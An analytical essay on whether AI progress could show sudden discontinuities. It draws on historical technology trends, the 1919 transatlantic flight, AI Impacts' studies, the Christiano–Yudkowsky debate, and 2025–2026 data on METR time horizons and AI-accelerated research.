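A list of technologies that weren't chosen for their discontinuities would give a better base rate. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list and judged, mostly from their Wikipedia entries, whether each had ever shown a discontinuity. He thought 19 had, 13 might have and 18 probably had not.

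He called 12 of the jumps big, and assumed that closer study would confirm a third of those as large and robust. From this he estimated a roughly 10 per cent chance that a technology ever has such a jump, and about a 1 per cent chance per year if it does. For AI he raised the overall chance to 30 per cent, but he admitted that he hadn't done this in a principled way.

A commenter who had worked on the AI Impacts investigation noted that it covered eight of the technologies on the list. Sempere had marked seven of the eight as plausibly big jumps, and AI Impacts found jumps in three. This is close to the one-third rate Sempere had assumed, though eight cases are too few to support a firm conclusion. The commenter also said that a broad field like robotics is more likely to have a jump somewhere than a narrow one like condoms. AI is a broad field too, but many of its possible jumps, such as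 one in diagnosing cancer, would not be very worrying.

Sempere counts aviation as a jump because of the Wright brothers' rapid progress, not the Atlantic crossing. Aviation therefore adds to both base rates, but for different reasons.

Another commenter thought the whole question nearly useless because, with enough archival work, almost anything looks continuous to a historian, even if it surprised everyone outside a small group of specialists. The commenter would rather ask whether the effects were sudden for other large groups and the decisions they had to make. The flight is nearly the opposite case, since the record jumped in a day but ordinary passengers waited twenty years for an aeroplane service.

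### Could AI cross a similar threshold?

Two of the arguments about AI that AI Impacts reviewed resemble Grace's explanation of the 1919 discontinuity, in which the speed of aeroplanes mattered only once they had the range to cross the Atlantic.

The argument from uneven skills is that a machine must be adequate at every part of a job before it can replace a person. By the time it is adequate at the hardest part, it may be far better than people at the rest. For example, self-driving cars might be much better than human drivers at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe enough to be allowed on roads. The hard part of crossing the Atlantic by aeroplane was range, and aeroplanes had been faster than ships for years before they could fly that far.

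AI Impacts replies that one kind of machine often replaces another, so if large jumps are rare, such replacements can't often cause them. People can also use a machine for the parts of a job it does well before it can do the whole job, as drivers already do with computer navigation. The group concedes that this doesn't work for every skill. For example, a human driver can't use the quick reactions of a computer that can't yet drive safely.

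The argument from payoff thresholds is that smooth technical progress can suddenly become valuable, as when gradually improving boats can finally reach the next island. AI Impacts replies that people will spend more to reach a valuable threshold, until the cost cancels much of the gain. Its example is nuclear weapons, which were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per unit of weight but not obviously cheaper per unit of energy.

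One can extend the analogy to AI research, although this inference goes beyond what Grace and AI Impacts argue. AI systems write code much faster than people, but if a project needs a person at some stage, that person limits its pace. A system that could do every stage alone would work at its own speed, and years of gradual improvement in speed would take effect at once.

The analogy holds only if partial automation is of little use. An aeroplane that can fly half-way across the Atlantic is no help in crossing it, but it could carry round-the-world travellers for part of their trip, and the round-the-world record jumped much less.

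So far, AI research looks more like the journey round the world. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI was automating some components of AI research while humans remained involved. Each component that AI takes over can speed up the work a little, which leaves a smaller jump at the end unless the last human tasks cause most of the delay.

People who followed aircraft range before 1919 could have anticipated the jump, because they knew how wide the ocean was. People can also follow trends in AI, but nobody knows what level of capability would start a fast takeoff, or whether there is only one such threshold.

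### The case for smooth progress and the case for jumps

Two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, debated at length in 2021 whether AI progress will be gradual or sudden. Christiano is a gradualist who expects fairly smooth progress on anything that many people are working hard to improve. Yudkowsky thinks a sudden jump in AI is much more likely.

When aeroplanes came up in the debate, Christiano thought that the Wright Flyer had to become much better before it was important, and that this was closely related to why so few people had been working on flight. As aeroplanes improved, flying became more like an industry. On this view, by the time a technology matters a lot, many people are already improving it and have found most of the easy gains.

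Some data from AI Impacts support the gradualists. Sixteen of its trends measured a feature of a product, such as the size of ships, and these averaged 4.6 discontinuities each. Another six came closer to measuring what the product was for, such as how much cotton one person could gin in a day. Those averaged 0.3, and none of their discontinuities was large. Six trends are not many, but the difference is in the direction gradualists would predict. The small steps in the liners' record also fit their view.

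But the liners are also the best example for the other side, because the machine that finally beat them came from outside their competition.

Whether a field counts as crowded depends on how broadly it is defined. In 1919 many companies were carrying people across the Atlantic, but only a few teams were trying to fly across without stopping. If a small group discovered a much better way to build AI, a gradualist could say afterwards that hardly anyone else had been working on that method, which would make the gradualist's theory very hard to refute. A better defence is that such cases account for only a small share of all progress. The 14 per cent figure, which is probably too high, gives that defence some support.

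A related argument is that intelligence might depend on one simple insight, and whoever found it would leap ahead. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps are rare. It would find the argument compelling if there were strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple, and if simple inventions turned out to cause jumps often.

Sudden investment could also cause a jump without any new idea. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), about ten times as many as the largest earlier language model, released only months before.

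Commenters on Sempere's post disagreed about whether GPT-3 was a jump. One called it an almost central example of continuous progress, because OpenAI had scaled up along a known relationship between a model's size and how well it predicts text. Another replied that a model could be on trend at predicting text and still jump in something more important, such as reasoning or writing code, but doubted that GPT-3 had done so.

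### Image recognition and chess

AI Impacts measured two AI trends and found no discontinuity of ten years or more in either. One was image recognition, where a neural network called AlexNet won a well-known contest by a wide margin in 2012. The group compared AlexNet's error rate with contest results from only the previous two years, so this is weak evidence that progress was smooth.

The other AI trend that AI Impacts studied was computer chess. Ratings there rose smoothly, and they are better evidence because they cover 34 years. Even so, chess is a narrow skill, and two trends provide little evidence about AI in general. AI Impacts did not investigate a claim that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself several board games, was a jump in the ability of a single system to play different games.

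### Time horizons in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now have a broader measure than chess ratings. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is how long a skilled person would need to do the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) tested models from 2019 to 2025 and found that their time horizons had doubled about every seven months.

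Progress has since sped up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time of the time horizon at about 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

By AI Impacts' formula, AI is about 13 months ahead of the older trend. Going from one hour to 27 hours takes about 4.8 doublings, which would have taken 33 months at the old rate but took 20. The 13-month figure is rough because the tasks changed, and it combines the progress of many models over those 20 months.

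A later starting point makes the lead smaller. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* starts from a model with a time horizon of about five hours and calculates that the long-run trend would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. A 27-hour time horizon is only a few months ahead of that forecast.

These numbers depend on the scale, as the flight's did. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The same number of doublings can therefore represent quite different amounts of progress.

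The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the time horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. At the current rate, that is only about four months of progress.

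A more serious objection is that test tasks may be a poor guide to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the length of tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, based on METR's tests, with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If Naam is right, test records may be well ahead of ordinary use, as record Atlantic crossings were.

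### How a steep trend hides large jumps

When a trend is this steep, "years ahead" is not a good guide to a jump's size or importance. The table shows how far ahead of trend a model would be if it suddenly raised the time horizon from 27 hours to a higher value. The figures are new calculations using AI Impacts' formula for exponential trends.

| New time horizon | Years ahead if the trend doubles every 7 months | Years ahead if it doubles every 3.6 months |
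|---|---|---|
| 54 hours | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2,000 hours (about a working year) | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 80,000 hours (about a working life) | 6.7 | 3.5 |

A model that went overnight from doing tasks that take a person about a day to doing tasks that take a whole career would probably change the world, but it would not count as even a moderate discontinuity, which requires a jump of ten years ahead of the trend. If task length doubles every seven months, a ten-year jump would mean doing tasks that take a person about 2,000 working years.

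If spending on the largest AI projects grew tenfold every year, a project 10,000 times as expensive as any before it would be only four years ahead of the trend. The absence of ten-year jumps in AI is therefore weaker evidence of smooth progress than it would be in a slow-moving field like shipbuilding.

### Faster progress without a jump

The rate of progress can also change without any jump. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading AI company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted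 most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check this estimate properly.

This finding relies on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale (Epoch AI, *Epoch Capabilities Index*). In *dprkay's Shortform*, a pseudonymous LessWrong comment, dprkay (2026) suggests that the scores fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress about 1.6 times as fast as before. METR argues against a jump alone, but dprkay's reading combines a jump with faster progress. These possibilities are hard to tell apart with so few models.

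In October 2026, by contrast, Google found no significant overall acceleration of its own AI research. Its models' capabilities had risen at a steady rate, apart from an above-trend score for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

However, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in late November the head of Google DeepMind called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains. The two statements leave different impressions, but they are compatible if AI's help has grown since October or if he was describing help with parts of the work.

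Even if AI progress has doubled in speed, the change would barely register on AI Impacts' measure of discontinuity. AI would gain one year on the old trend for each year the faster rate lasted, so after a decade it would be ten years ahead, without any single jump. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. That would be a fast takeoff with or without a discontinuity.

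The historical cases offer some evidence about changes in the rate of progress. Grace noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. She called this a quick observation that needed checking. The flight fits the pattern, since the record speed for crossing the Atlantic rose about sixteen times as fast between 1919 and 1938 as it had when liners set the record. If the pattern holds for AI, a discontinuity would be a warning of faster progress to come. But the lack of one would not be very reassuring, because on a trend as steep as AI's, the rate of progress could change without a measurable discontinuity.

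The history of transport provides little evidence about whether faster research leads to still faster research. AI Impacts had doubted this feedback loop because feedback is common and rarely goes far, and it wanted quantitative evidence that AI would be different. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) treats the METR findings as a strong reason to expect AI to automate AI research soon, but only a moderate reason to expect progress to keep accelerating afterwards. Research at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed without running short of computing power for experiments, which rules out the most pessimistic views about that limit, though Davidson thinks a shortage could still come later.
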